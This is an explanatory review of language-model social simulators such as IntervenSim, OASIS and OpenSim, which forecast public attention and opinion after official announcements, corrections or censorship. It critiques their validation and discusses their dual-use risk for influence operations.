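# Simulating public responses to official interventions, and the risk of use in influence operations

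## What these simulators are for and why they raise concern

A simulated public is a computer model of how people respond to a news story. Software agents take the place of readers and commenters, and some models now include agents for officials too. The model forecasts how many people will look at the story each day, how much they will discuss it, and whether their opinions will change. Since about 2023, researchers have built many of these agents from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

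If word gets out that a school cafeteria has served spoiled pork, officials must decide whether and when to make a statement. A statement might calm parents, but it will also spread the story to people who had missed it. Saying nothing might let the story fade, or it might look like a cover-up. *IntervenSim* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulated a real event of this kind, with early publicity followed by a formal announcement. Attention in the model peaked twice, and the second peak disappeared when the simulation was rerun without the announcement. In the full run, the announcement also turned the simulated public from criticism towards support. If the model is right, the announcement brought both approval and a second round of attention. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe how the real public would have reacted without the announcement.

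A health agency would want such a forecast before drafting a statement, and a platform would want one to judge whether adding a correction or slowing the story's spread would settle the matter or inflame it. A propagandist hoping to turn parents against the authorities could use the same model to learn when a new accusation would revive the story.

The cafeteria announcement is an *intervention*, a public act by a government, platform, media outlet or opinion leader meant to change how a story spreads or how people understand it. Restricting the story would also be an intervention. *Collective attention* is how much of a public looks at or discusses a story over time. Researchers usually measure it in views, comments and shares, so a view from an alarmed parent counts the same as one from a bored passer-by. An *influence operation* is an organised effort to shift what a public believes or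 discusses, often by people who hide who they are or that they are working together. Interventions and influence operations are not always easy to tell apart, since a signed public-health campaign also sets out to shift beliefs. But a ministry that posts its message through fake citizen accounts has moved from open persuasion to a covert operation.

### Attention and interpretation

An official statement can change how much people think about the spoiled pork. It can also change what they think the episode is about, such as one careless supplier or a school system that hides its mistakes. Communication researchers call the first effect agenda-setting and the second framing.

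Researchers have studied agenda-setting for longer. During the 1968 US presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day, and compared the answers with the previous month's news. The two matched closely. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to a subject from the length and position of stories about it. In a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counted more than 300 published studies of the effect. Most comparisons give a correlation of 0.5 or more between the media's ranking of issues and the public's, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

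A correlation between news coverage and public concern doesn't show which causes the other, since editors also respond to their readers' worries. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) called the evidence mixed, but on the whole they read it as supporting a link, often a causal one, especially for matters remote from daily life such as foreign policy. In one of their cases, the share of Texas poll respondents who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while crime itself was falling. Public concern followed the pattern of newspaper crime coverage (a correlation of 0.70), and it followed stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person slightly more closely (0.78). The way a story describes its subject can evidently affect how much attention the subject gets.

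Heavy coverage can also fail to influence the public. American news media covered Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky relentlessly, yet most of the public declined to judge his presidency by it. McCombs explains such failures by people's "need for orientation", which is high when a topic seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. The correlation between television's agenda and voters' own was 0.05 among those with a low need and 0.55 among those with a high need. In a simulation of the cafeteria story, parents at the school should therefore follow every announcement closely, while most other people should barely notice. A model in which every agent heeds every announcement will forecast too much attention.

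The 1972 study dealt only with attention. Researchers added the second step later, when they asked which attributes of an issue or candidate the news stressed. Textbook summaries such as A First Look at Communication's *Theory Abstracts* now present both steps as McCombs and Shaw's theory. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the fuller account of framing, which it defines as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. Other participants were offered the same two programmes, described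 as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option.

Scholars disagree about whether framing is just agenda-setting applied to attributes. In *Thoughts on Agenda Setting, Framing, and Priming*, Weaver (2007) thinks the two overlap but are not identical, because framing also includes causal reasoning and moral judgement. He considers framing less well defined than agenda-setting. This vagueness also makes framing harder to simulate, because a modeller must define a change of frame before trying to forecast one, whereas views are easy to count.

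The source of a frame also matters. In Taipei's 1994 mayoral election, voters' images of the candidates resembled the newspapers' descriptions but did not significantly match television's. McCombs attributes this to voters knowing that the government and the ruling party controlled the stations. An official announcement about spoiled pork might meet the same resistance, and a simulated public that trusts officials more than the real public does would not reproduce it.

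### From fixed rules to language models

Social scientists were simulating populations long before language models existed. Their method, agent-based modelling, gives each simulated individual a rule of behaviour and lets the individuals react to one another. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) simulated members of two groups who move if their own group is in the minority in their immediate neighbourhood. Each move changes both the old neighbourhood and the new one, so other agents now have reason to move, and the process repeats. According to American Scientist (2013), residents who would be happy with an even mix end up in enclaves where about 80% of their neighbours are of their own race. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, had already used such a model to examine how far an observer can infer people's preferences from the pattern they produce.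 The enclaves suggest caution about such inferences, because they look like the result of much stronger preferences than the residents have.

In the 1990s, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built Sugarscape, a larger artificial world whose agents forage for sugar on a grid. Adding further rules let them study migration, combat and the spread of disease.

These models are valuable because anyone can read the rule, change it and see what follows. But the modeller chooses the rule, and the forecast depends on that choice. In the cafeteria case, a modeller might assume that each parent shares the story once three friends have shared it, and that an official statement halves the chance of sharing. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes how critics came to see such models as a record of the modeller's intuitions. With enough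 adjustable assumptions, a model can fit almost any data. Even Schelling's model made segregation look like the natural result of private dislikes, and left out redlining and structural racism. Other researchers often could not replicate published models, and some findings turned out to be the results of software bugs. From about 2010, the method lost ground to the analysis of real digital data.

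Language models revived the approach. In 2023 researchers populated an artificial town, much like the computer game The Sims, with agents that conversed and remembered one another, and many similar projects followed. A *language-model agent* is a simulated actor. A large language model writes its decisions from a description of its character, memory and situation. In the cafeteria case, the model might receive a description of a mother of two who distrusts the local council, a record of what she has read so far and the text of the official statement. It then writes what she does next. No one has to choose a threshold for sharing. The wording of the statement can now make a difference too. A frank apology and an evasive one may draw different replies, whereas the older model would have treated both as "announcement".

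When a language model determines how simulated people behave, nobody can read the rule they follow. Larooij and Törnberg point out that a language model's output depends on billions of parameters, that the same input can yield different outputs, and that the models tend to portray social groups as stereotypes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews in which agents drift towards an "average persona" and vary less than real populations do. This makes controversies harder to forecast, because they often depend on the people who are furthest from average. A simulation that reproduces a past event may also be repeating accounts of it from the model's training data rather than predicting it.

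*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that seemingly trivial details can greatly change a simulation's results. Its agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and varied only whether this description appeared as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Over 30 runs for each layout with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate changed by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change in layout shifted the rate by only one point in another company's model. Modellers therefore cannot assume that a result will hold when they switch models or reformat a prompt, and have to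 test it each time.

Rule-based and language-model simulations also share a weakness. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a collective pattern does not identify the rule that produced it. A second peak of attention in the cafeteria story could come from the announcement, from the agents' arguments with one another, or from something the language model had learned about how scandals usually go. Rerunning the model without the announcement helps separate these possible causes, but only within the model.

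### Misuse and error

Research is *dual use* when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) applies this idea to simulated populations. A model of the crowd at a large event can help planners find the weak points in an evacuation, or help an attacker cause the most harm. A model of how immigrants respond to policy can improve housing or health services, or help a hostile government find the harshest workable deportation strategy. In both examples, whether the same technology helps or harms depends on who holds it and what power they have over the people in the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could similarly use their own system to look for ways to amplify, suppress or reframe public attention.

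The other worry is that well-meaning officials might trust a simulator that is wrong. They might keep quiet about the pork because the model predicted that the story would soon fade, and leave parents without information about what their children had eaten. Weak testing in the field makes this a real possibility. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", where *validation* means checking a simulator's output against what real people or events did. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) counts 22 of the 35 papers reviewed by Larooij and Törnberg as relying mainly on whether the simulation seemed believable. But an agent can write a convincing angry comment while the model around it gets the size and timing of the anger wrong. For this reason, Ye and colleagues would hold claims about policies and interventions to the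 strictest checks, well above those for simulations that only suggest hypotheses.

Each test that a simulator passes gives both the health agency and the propagandist more reason to rely on it. A failed test does not remove the danger of misuse, because a covert campaign can probably tolerate a less accurate tool than a public agency can. A bad forecast may do the campaign little harm beyond wasted effort. Evidence about accuracy therefore cannot by itself settle whether a simulator is safe to release or fit to use, and Luo and colleagues accordingly propose preconditions that concern the people using it as well as the model.

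A person who has to judge one of these tools needs answers to several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. How does the simulator represent interventions, and which parts of a real platform does it leave out?
2. When its makers change one thing, such as the day of an announcement, do the results agree with what real interventions have done?
3. Do the simulated people behave like real ones, including those far from the average?
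4. What changes when the user stops asking what a given intervention would do and has the simulator search for the one that scores best?
5. What can defenders learn by simulating influence campaigns themselves?
6. Who could misuse the simulator, and what would it add to the means they already have?
7. What should its makers publish, and who should have access to the rest?
8. Under what conditions should a government, a platform or a campaign use it?

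## Building a simulator that includes interventions

In most earlier simulators, the news event stays fixed once the run begins. Simulated readers can react to the spoiled pork and argue about it, but no official can answer them and no newspaper can revive the story. Zhang and colleagues built IntervenSim so that the event could change during the run. It has two kinds of agent. A *source agent* represents a government, institution, media outlet or opinion leader that can intervene in the story. A *crowd agent* represents a whole social group, such as undergraduates or full-time teachers. The simulation covers a week, one day at a time, and the source agents take account of the crowd's response before they act again.

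### One simulated day

Take the pork story on its third day. Each source agent starts with a description of the event, a summary of public opinion, the story's current visibility and a list of its own earlier interventions. It also has a policy priority and an assessment of the risk to the public. From this material a language model reasons its way to one of five interventions, or to doing nothing:

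- *Prohibition* restricts the story's spread, for instance by blocking posts about the cafeteria.
- *Refutation* counters a false claim, such as a rumour that pupils have died.
- *Publicity* gives the story more exposure.
- *Response* offers the reaction of an institution or opinion leader.
- *Announcement* is a formal statement or clarification, such as the result of an inspection.

Publicity draws attention to the story, while refutations, responses and announcements affect its framing. These categories are broad, and a source agent outputs only its reasoning, the type of intervention and the effect it expects, not a draft of the statement. Unless the user describes the wording elsewhere, the simulated crowd cannot respond differently to a frank apology and an evasive one. The older rule-based models have the same limitation.

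The crowd agents act next. Each has a written state of mind, a memory and an opinion score, and receives the day's interventions and a summary of the crowd's overall opinion. It decides how open to be to other groups, exchanges messages with those it has selected, and may then revise its opinion. The language model determines the new opinion if there was an intervention or a discussion that day, and a simple averaging formula determines it otherwise.

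Finally, the language model estimates how many views, likes, comments and shares each group produces, and the simulator pools the results. The model's instructions include the assumption that stronger positive opinions generally go with higher engagement, which matters when simulating scandals. In the pork story, the first wave of attention was criticism, so a model that followed this guidance closely would underestimate it.

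The simulator adds day three's figures to the record of the event, and the source agents read that record on day four. An official agent that kept quiet on day three may now see rising anger and make an announcement. Zhang and colleagues call this a closed loop, and it lets the simulation produce sequences of action and reaction that nobody scripted. It also lets errors accumulate. If the model overestimates the anger on day three, the official agent will respond to a public mood that never existed, and the crowd will react to that response for the rest of the week.

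### Choosing the crowd

IntervenSim uses only a handful of crowd agents, so its results depend heavily on which groups they represent. It chooses these groups in two stages. A language model first identifies the story's country and subject area, and the program looks up a stored breakdown of the matching population, or searches the web if it has none. Some of the same researchers had developed this step for an earlier system, *GA-S³* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which divided the people in Chinese education into 58.0 million students and 3.45 million teachers, and then into ever smaller groups, such as 50,600 full-time researchers.

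IntervenSim adds the second stage. The language model proposes subgroups that suit the particular event, and each receives a relevance score:

relevance = λ × (similarity in meaning) + (1 − λ) × (the language model's own rating)

The program measures similarity in meaning by converting the subgroup and the event into lists of numbers and comparing them. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between this comparison and the model's rating. IntervenSim keeps a fixed number of top-scoring subgroups, plus any others that score at least 0.7. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, master's students of mathematics score 0.91, spectators 0.72 and researchers 0.42, so IntervenSim would exclude the researchers unless they were among the top-scoring subgroups.

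The filter roughly corresponds to McCombs's need for orientation, since it limits the simulation to people with a reason to care about the event. But it selects them using only what is known about the event at the start. If it emerged on day four that a politician's brother owned the pork supplier, people with no interest in school meals would join the argument, and the simulation would have no agents to represent them.

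Group sizes largely determine the size of the forecast. When Zhang, Song and colleagues removed the population figures from GA-S³, its average error rose from about 17% to more than 1,400%. Figures invented by a language model worked almost as well as real ones, with an error of 17.23% against 17.17%, so the simulator evidently needs only a rough estimate of how many people might look.

A simulator may not need the right people to forecast views accurately. GA-S³ simulated the pork story with students and teachers, and the population it used for education includes school staff and retirees but no parents. It still forecast 41.7 million views, close to the actual 41.4 million. A health agency could not learn from that match how parents would take its statement.

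The groups in GA-S³ also have fixed temperaments. It labels all 19.7 million undergraduates "susceptible", meaning that their emotions swing widely, and all 2 million full-time teachers "calm". These labels help the simulation behave as its makers expect, but they are stereotypes. The simulation doesn't separately represent undergraduates who stay calm about bad pork.

### Averaging opinions

The averaging formula comes from a much older line of research. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with an average of the opinions around them. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, every neighbour counts equally:

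new opinion of *i* = (sum of the opinions of *i*'s neighbours) ÷ (number of neighbours)

Under mild conditions, everyone ends up agreeing. That makes the rule a poor description of a public that stays divided. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, studied a variant in which people listen only to those who already think much as they do. Agent *i* averages the opinion of agent *j* only if

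|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| ≤ ε

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are their current opinions and ε, the confidence bound, is the largest disagreement across which one agent will still listen to another. An agent always counts its own opinion.

Suppose four groups have opinions about the school authorities on a scale from 0 (wholly critical) to 1 (wholly supportive). They start at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and in each round every group averages its opinion with those within ε = 0.25 of its own. In the first round, the group at 0.1 averages with the group at 0.3 and moves to 0.2. The group at 0.5 also averages with the group at 0.3 and moves to 0.4. The group at 0.3 stays where it is because its two neighbours are equally far away on either side. The group at 0.9 has no neighbour within 0.25, so it does not move. After the second round, the first three groups are all at 0.3 and the fourth is still at 0.9. They are too far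 apart to influence each other, so the split is permanent.

With ε at 1, every group listens to every other. All four move to 0.45 in a single round.

Now suppose that, before any averaging, officials admit in a report that the pork was spoiled, and the strongest supporters drop from 0.9 to 0.7. They are then close enough to the group at 0.5 for the two groups to influence each other.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
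|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention, ε = 0.25** | | | | |
| Start | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After one round | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After two rounds (final) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Intervention moves D to 0.7, ε = 0.25** | | | | |
| Start | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| After one round | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After four rounds (final) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The report lowers one group's support, but the three critical groups finish at 0.4 instead of the 0.3 they would have reached without it. Average support falls from 0.45 to 0.40, and the split disappears. The report therefore helps the authorities if they want less division, but not if they want more support.

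A small difference in how far the report moves the supporters can also change the outcome. If it had moved them only to 0.8, they would still have been out of reach, and the public would have stayed divided. The value of ε matters just as much. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, opinions fragment when ε is below a critical value, but the change from fragmentation to consensus is irregular, and a larger ε does not always bring more agreement.

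In IntervenSim, the language model picks ε for each crowd agent when the agent decides how open to be. Because nobody measures ε, a forecast of lasting division could depend on a number that the model made up. The instructions to crowd agents also put opinions between −1 and 1, while the formula assumes a range from 0 to 1. Without a conversion, an agent at −1 with ε set to 1 would ignore everyone with a positive opinion, even though that setting is supposed to make it open to everybody.

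The formula doesn't account for group size either, so a group of 50,600 researchers influences its neighbours as much as one of 19.7 million undergraduates. DeGroot's general model allows for unequal influence, so IntervenSim could have weighted groups by size.

Plain averaging also seems to describe real opinion badly. *S³* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) tested DeGroot's rule on social-media data and found a mean squared error of 5.614 and a correlation of 0.373 with the real course of opinion. The paper's language-model agents had an error of 0.182 and a correlation of 0.858. A neural network trained on half of the data had a still lower error of 0.060. IntervenSim is less exposed to this weakness than a pure averaging model, because the language model makes the decision when there is an intervention.

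### Fit to a week of real traffic

Zhang and colleagues tested IntervenSim on a collection of real events from X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, each with seven days of traffic. Their main measure is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

MAPE = average of |forecast − real| ÷ real, × 100

IntervenSim's average error was 9.63%, against 16.48% for GA-S³. An error of 10% would mean, for example, forecasting 900,000 views for a story that drew a million. The error was about 69% for both a method that matches a story to familiar stages of popularity and a version of S³ with 1,000 fixed agents, whose results the researchers scaled up to the whole population. S³ was designed around a real network of users, so this was hardly a fair test of it.

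IntervenSim's simulated curves were also closer to the real ones than GA-S³'s. The distance between simulated and real curves, measured by dynamic time warping, was 4.3 million for IntervenSim and 13 million for GA-S³. IntervenSim's distance was therefore about a third of GA-S³'s, although Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as an order of magnitude.

IntervenSim's lead over GA-S³ is less certain than it looks, because the two systems may have been tested on different sets of events. The scores for the older methods are identical to those that Zhang, Song and colleagues published in 2025 for a set of 30 events, but IntervenSim's examples include events numbered as high as 55. Its average may include these later additions.

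In the published procedure, the source agents choose interventions for themselves, but the standard condition in the what-if runs uses the timing of the real interventions. Zhang and colleagues do not make clear which arrangement produced the 9.63%. If IntervenSim was given the date of a real announcement, it had a strong hint about when attention would rise again, which GA-S³ did not have. The result would still be useful to an official who has already fixed the date of a statement, but it would be weaker evidence of how well IntervenSim can forecast a week in which nobody yet knows what the officials will do.

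A good fit also doesn't show what caused the curve. GA-S³ has no source agents, yet Zhang, Song and colleagues report that its forecast closely matched the real curve of the pork story, which had two peaks. Its simulated emotions also had two peaks. The researchers had told the agents in advance that attention usually surges and then fades, and that an explosive event may have a second, smaller peak. So GA-S³ reproduced the second peak without the announcement that the other system used.

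Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration three times and report a Z-score, a measure of how far results stray from their average, of 0.73. They treat anything below 1 as highly reproducible. But with only three runs, a score measured from the runs' own average can't go much above 1, however widely they scatter. Using 30 runs per condition, as Ye and colleagues did in their audit, would test reproducibility far better.

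IntervenSim is cheap to run. Its agents use Meta's LLaMA3-8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, on the researchers' own machines. A simulated event takes 482 seconds (about eight minutes), compared with 776 for GA-S³. IntervenSim is faster because it uses fewer agents, 10 on average instead of 16, although each one takes longer (89 seconds instead of 49). These figures are not quite consistent, because ten agents at 89 seconds each would need almost 15 minutes if they ran one after another. The system also relies on GPT-4o, a larger model that OpenAI provides over the internet, to generate the social groups. Even so, a town council or a small propaganda outfit could afford to run the simulator many times.

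### What the intervention module adds

IntervenSim differs from GA-S³ in three ways, any of which might explain its lower error. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues switched the three corresponding modules on and off. One chooses crowd agents by their relevance to the event, another adds the source agents and their interventions, and the third lets crowd agents discuss the event and change one another's opinions.

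| Relevant groups | Interventions | Opinion exchange | Error (MAPE) | Average number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 16.48% | 16 |
| yes | – | – | 16.90% | 6 |
| – | yes | – | 15.59% | 20 |
| – | – | yes | 16.12% | 16 |
| yes | yes | – | 12.03% | 10 |
| yes | – | yes | 14.72% | 6 |
| – | yes | yes | 13.48% | 20 |
| yes | yes | yes | 9.63% | 10 |

Adding interventions to the otherwise complete system reduces the error by about five percentage points, from 14.72% to 9.63%, but adding them to the bare GA-S³ design reduces it by less than one point, from 16.48% to 15.59%. Interventions help much more when the crowd consists of groups chosen for the event. A plausible reason is that an announcement about a school cafeteria has a clearer effect on simulated people with some connection to schools.

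The last column shows how few agents produce these results. Turning on the intervention module raises the average number of agents by four, which implies about four source agents and six crowd agents in the full system. About six simulated groups therefore represent tens of millions of people. Choosing the groups by relevance does not improve accuracy by itself (16.90% against 16.48%), but it lets six groups do nearly as well as sixteen.

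The paper's text disagrees with this table in two places. It cites the run with interventions alone as an example of what happens when interventions are removed, although the table shows them switched on. It also presents the full system as the best overall. The full system has the best percentage error, but the system without relevance-based groups does slightly better on a measure that compares the distribution of engagement (0.1111 against 0.1159, where lower is better). Neither error changes the five-point difference, but the table is a more reliable source than the text for the module's effect.

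Replacing LLaMA3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model of similar size, raised the full system's error only to 10.16%, so the average fit does not depend on one particular model. The two models could still give very different results for a particular intervention, because large differences can cancel out in an average.

### Individuals, groups and feeds

Some simulations use one agent to stand for millions of people, but in S³ each agent represents one real user. Gao and colleagues collected one network of 8,563 users discussing gender discrimination and another of 17,945 discussing nuclear energy, and inferred each person's age, gender and occupation, partly from their posts. A message travels only from a user to that user's followers. An agent that receives a message may become calmer or more agitated, and its attitude may change. It can forward the message, write something new or do nothing.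 Unlike a model of six groups, this design can show which people carried a story from one community to another.

The extra detail does not guarantee a better forecast. Gao and colleagues compared S³ with two much simpler models of how information spreads, in which each user passes a message on according to a fixed rule or probability. S³ had the lowest error of the three on gender discrimination (0.051, against 0.065 for the better of the simple models) but the highest on nuclear energy (0.103, against 0.075).

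S³ has no feed algorithm, the software that decides which posts a user sees. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, made the feed a central part of their simulator. It can hold up to a million individual agents, with 21 possible actions, from reposting to muting someone. In its version of X, agents see posts from accounts they follow, along with posts from strangers that match their interests. In its version of Reddit, posts compete for places by a "hot score". For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is

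hot score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (time of posting in seconds) ÷ 45,000

Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post that appears 12.5 hours later needs only a tenth of the net votes to rank equally high. If an accusation about the cafeteria has 1,000 net upvotes, a correction posted 12.5 hours later needs 100 to match its rank. The ranking formula therefore affects whether anyone sees a late correction, regardless of its wording.

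Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with 198 real cascades, the chains of reposts through which a message spreads. The error was about 30%, which is not comparable with IntervenSim's figure because the measures differ. OASIS got the number of participants and the breadth of the cascades roughly right, but its chains of reposts were too short. Without the feed algorithm, information spread much less. A run with a million agents took 24 high-end graphics processors and up to a week.

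According to its documentation, AgentSociety places its agents in a simulated city rather than on a social-media platform. Its makers have run more than 10,000 agents, with millions of interactions among them and with their surroundings. This design would suit studying whether parents keep their children at home after the pork scandal. IntervenSim can't answer that question because its crowd only views, likes, comments and shares.

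| System | Each agent stands for | How a story reaches the agents | Feed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S³ | one real user | through the accounts a user follows | no |
| GA-S³ | a social group | each group receives the event directly | no |
| OASIS | one user | through followed accounts and recommendations | yes |
| AgentSociety | one person | through life in a simulated city | not its focus |
| IntervenSim | a social group or an institution | through the event record, interventions and discussion | no |

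Some of IntervenSim's developers have since questioned the fixed set of agents that all these designs share. In *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) point out that people join and leave online discussions, and that researchers can observe them only when they act. A simulator's account of their thoughts in between therefore can't be checked. Their alternative, OpenSim, forecasts at each step how many people will take part, draws them from a large pool and generates their contributions. The user must declare outside events as inputs, so an announcement would be a stated assumption and the simulator would generate only the public's response to it. This removes the ambiguity found in IntervenSim about who supplied the dates.

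The difficulty with OpenSim is knowing whom to put in the pool, because an official facing a new scandal does not yet know who will join in. With pools specific to each event, OpenSim reduced the gap between the simulated and real mix of responses by an average of 35% across five language models compared with an earlier crowd simulator, even though the earlier system had been given the real sequence of participants. But when one of the language models used a pool from outside the event, the gap was 66% larger than the earlier system's.

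Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that IntervenSim leaves out recommendation, ranking, moderation and the spread of stories between platforms. These omissions affect prohibitions more than announcements. An announcement works largely through how people interpret it, which a language model can at least attempt to simulate. A prohibition works by removing posts or pushing them down the feed, often without readers noticing, but IntervenSim has no feed. Instead, its crowd agents learn that a prohibition is in force, and the language model estimates how much less they will look at the story. The forecast thus reflects what the model has learned about censorship in general, not how a particular platform would carry it out. If blocked users took the pork story to another platform, the simulator would count their departure as a loss of interest.

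## Running what-if experiments and comparing them with real interventions

IntervenSim's average error measures how closely it reproduces a past week. An official deciding whether to speak about the spoiled pork needs forecasts of two possible weeks, one in which they speak and one in which they don't, and only one of them will happen. Simulators supply these forecasts through *what-if runs*, which repeat a simulation with one thing changed, such as the day of an announcement. The model's estimate of an intervention's effect is the difference between a run that includes it and a *matched baseline*, the same run without it.

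Zhang and colleagues began with a standard run of each event, in which the interventions happened on their real dates. They then made five kinds of change, which they call controls:

1. The crowd agents cannot comment.
2. No source agent intervenes.
3. The intervention happens on a different day.
4. The second of two interventions is missing.
5. The first of two interventions is missing.

### Eight stories with altered histories

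The published results cover eight events, with two of the controls for each. Zhang and colleagues present them as curves with verbal descriptions, so the table gives only the direction and approximate size of each change.

| Story (event number) | Real intervention | Change | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled pork in a school cafeteria (2) | publicity, then announcement | no announcement | second peak disappears |
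| | | no publicity | smaller first surge, less attention overall |
| Professor dismissed for academic dishonesty (7) | response | no comments | moderately less attention |
| | | no response | much less attention |
| 1,477 new students who enrolled late and lost their places (14) | response | no comments | moderately less attention |
| | | no response | much less attention |
| Former national football coach sentenced to 20 years (31) | announcement | no comments | moderately less attention |
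| | | no announcement | much less attention |
| Vocational student ranked 12th in a mathematics contest (44) | publicity | no comments | less attention, no second peak |
| | | no publicity | hardly any attention |
| Fire at a financial centre (49) | refutation | no comments | less participation, no second peak |
| | | no refutation | attention stays higher and peaks on day three |
| Student missing in Myanmar (54) | prohibition | no prohibition | attention keeps rising and stays high |
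| | | two days later | much the same as no prohibition |
| Plan to raise the retirement age (55) | late prohibition | no prohibition | weak initial response, no later surge |
| | | moved forward to day two | much less attention all week |

In most of these stories, announcements and responses draw attention that the story would not otherwise have had. This supports the worry that a statement about the pork will reach people who had missed the story.

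Only the fire story had a refutation, and it had the opposite effect. Without it, attention stays higher and peaks a day later. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere list refutation among the interventions that amplify engagement, but the pork and mathematics stories they cite had no refutation, so the fire run is the better guide to how the model behaves.

The experiments test restriction on two stories. Without any restriction, attention to the missing student story keeps climbing, and restricting it two days later than in reality does little better. In the retirement story, the real restriction came late. Without it, the story never attracts much attention in the simulation, while a restriction on day two cuts attention throughout the week. So in the model, early restriction works, while late restriction either fails or increases attention. Two dates per story are too few to show when restriction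 stops working.

In the retirement experiment, Zhang and colleagues also report a weak *initial* response in the run without the restriction. If the restriction came late, the runs with and without it should match until it occurs. If they did not, chance variation or some other difference between the runs produced part of the apparent backfire.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how different types of intervention affected opinion. In their results, announcements and refutations commonly lead to consensus, while responses often polarise opinion. Publicity tends to strengthen existing attitudes. Prohibitions usually weaken them, though excessive restriction can provoke a backlash. A press office would most like to use these findings, but the evidence for them is thin. The detailed examples of polarising responses are the dismissed professor and the late students, and the examples of consensus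 are the football coach and the fire. People may agree more readily about a convicted coach than about students who lost their university places. The researchers would have had to test a response and an announcement in the same story to separate the effect of the intervention type from that of the subject.

### Restriction compared with real censorship

Governments sometimes restrict information so abruptly that researchers can compare the days before and after. On 29 September 2014, three days after sit-in protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. To study how people respond to sudden censorship, Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a mainland location in the weeks around the block. After the block, anyone still posting from the mainland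 had to be using a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the censors by routing traffic through another country.

After the mainland block on Instagram, the number of people in the sample posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% kept posting. One VPN app was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before the block and the sixth a day later. Its new users could also reach other sites blocked by the firewall. Twitter had been unavailable on the mainland since 2009, but the rate of new Twitter sign-ups there rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. The protests themselves probably don't explain the increase, because there was no comparable jump during their first two days, or on the day of the block in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked.

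Hobbs and Roberts distinguish two ways censorship can backfire. In the Streisand effect, the attempt to hide something makes people want to see it. In what they call the gateway effect, people acquire a tool only to keep up an old habit, such as looking at friends' photographs, but the tool also gives them access to other forbidden material. They found a gateway effect and no Streisand effect, since Instagram lost almost half of its mainland users.

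In IntervenSim's retirement story, the late restriction increases attention to the story it restricts, which is a Streisand effect. The Instagram block supports the general idea that restriction can backfire, but not the way it backfires in the model. The block also shows a gap in what the simulator measures, which is the response to a single story on a single platform. If IntervenSim had forecast Instagram views, the block would have looked like a success. The forecast would have missed the consequences the government did not want, which appeared on Twitter and on blocked Wikipedia pages.

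The findings on timing are harder to compare. IntervenSim's results favour early restriction, while Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when censorship is sudden and blunt, as early restrictions in a crisis often are. But they studied one block of an entire platform, and losing access to their photographs gives people a stronger reason to install a VPN than the removal of posts about a pension policy does.

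They also stress that censorship does not always backfire, citing research in which even small obstacles greatly reduce what people read, especially when readers don't notice the censorship. IntervenSim cannot test unnoticed censorship, because it informs every crowd agent that a prohibition is in force.

### Corrections on a real platform

The best field evidence on refutation comes from Community Notes on X. Users write short corrections to misleading posts, and a note becomes visible once raters who usually disagree judge it helpful. Notes appear at different times and many posts never get one, so researchers can compare posts that were spreading in the same way until one received a note.

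*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) uses synthetic controls to estimate how each corrected post would have grown without the correction. The method combines uncorrected posts into a comparison that had grown in the same way up to the time of the correction, then uses the comparison's later growth as the estimate. In field research, this comparison built from real posts substitutes for a matched baseline.

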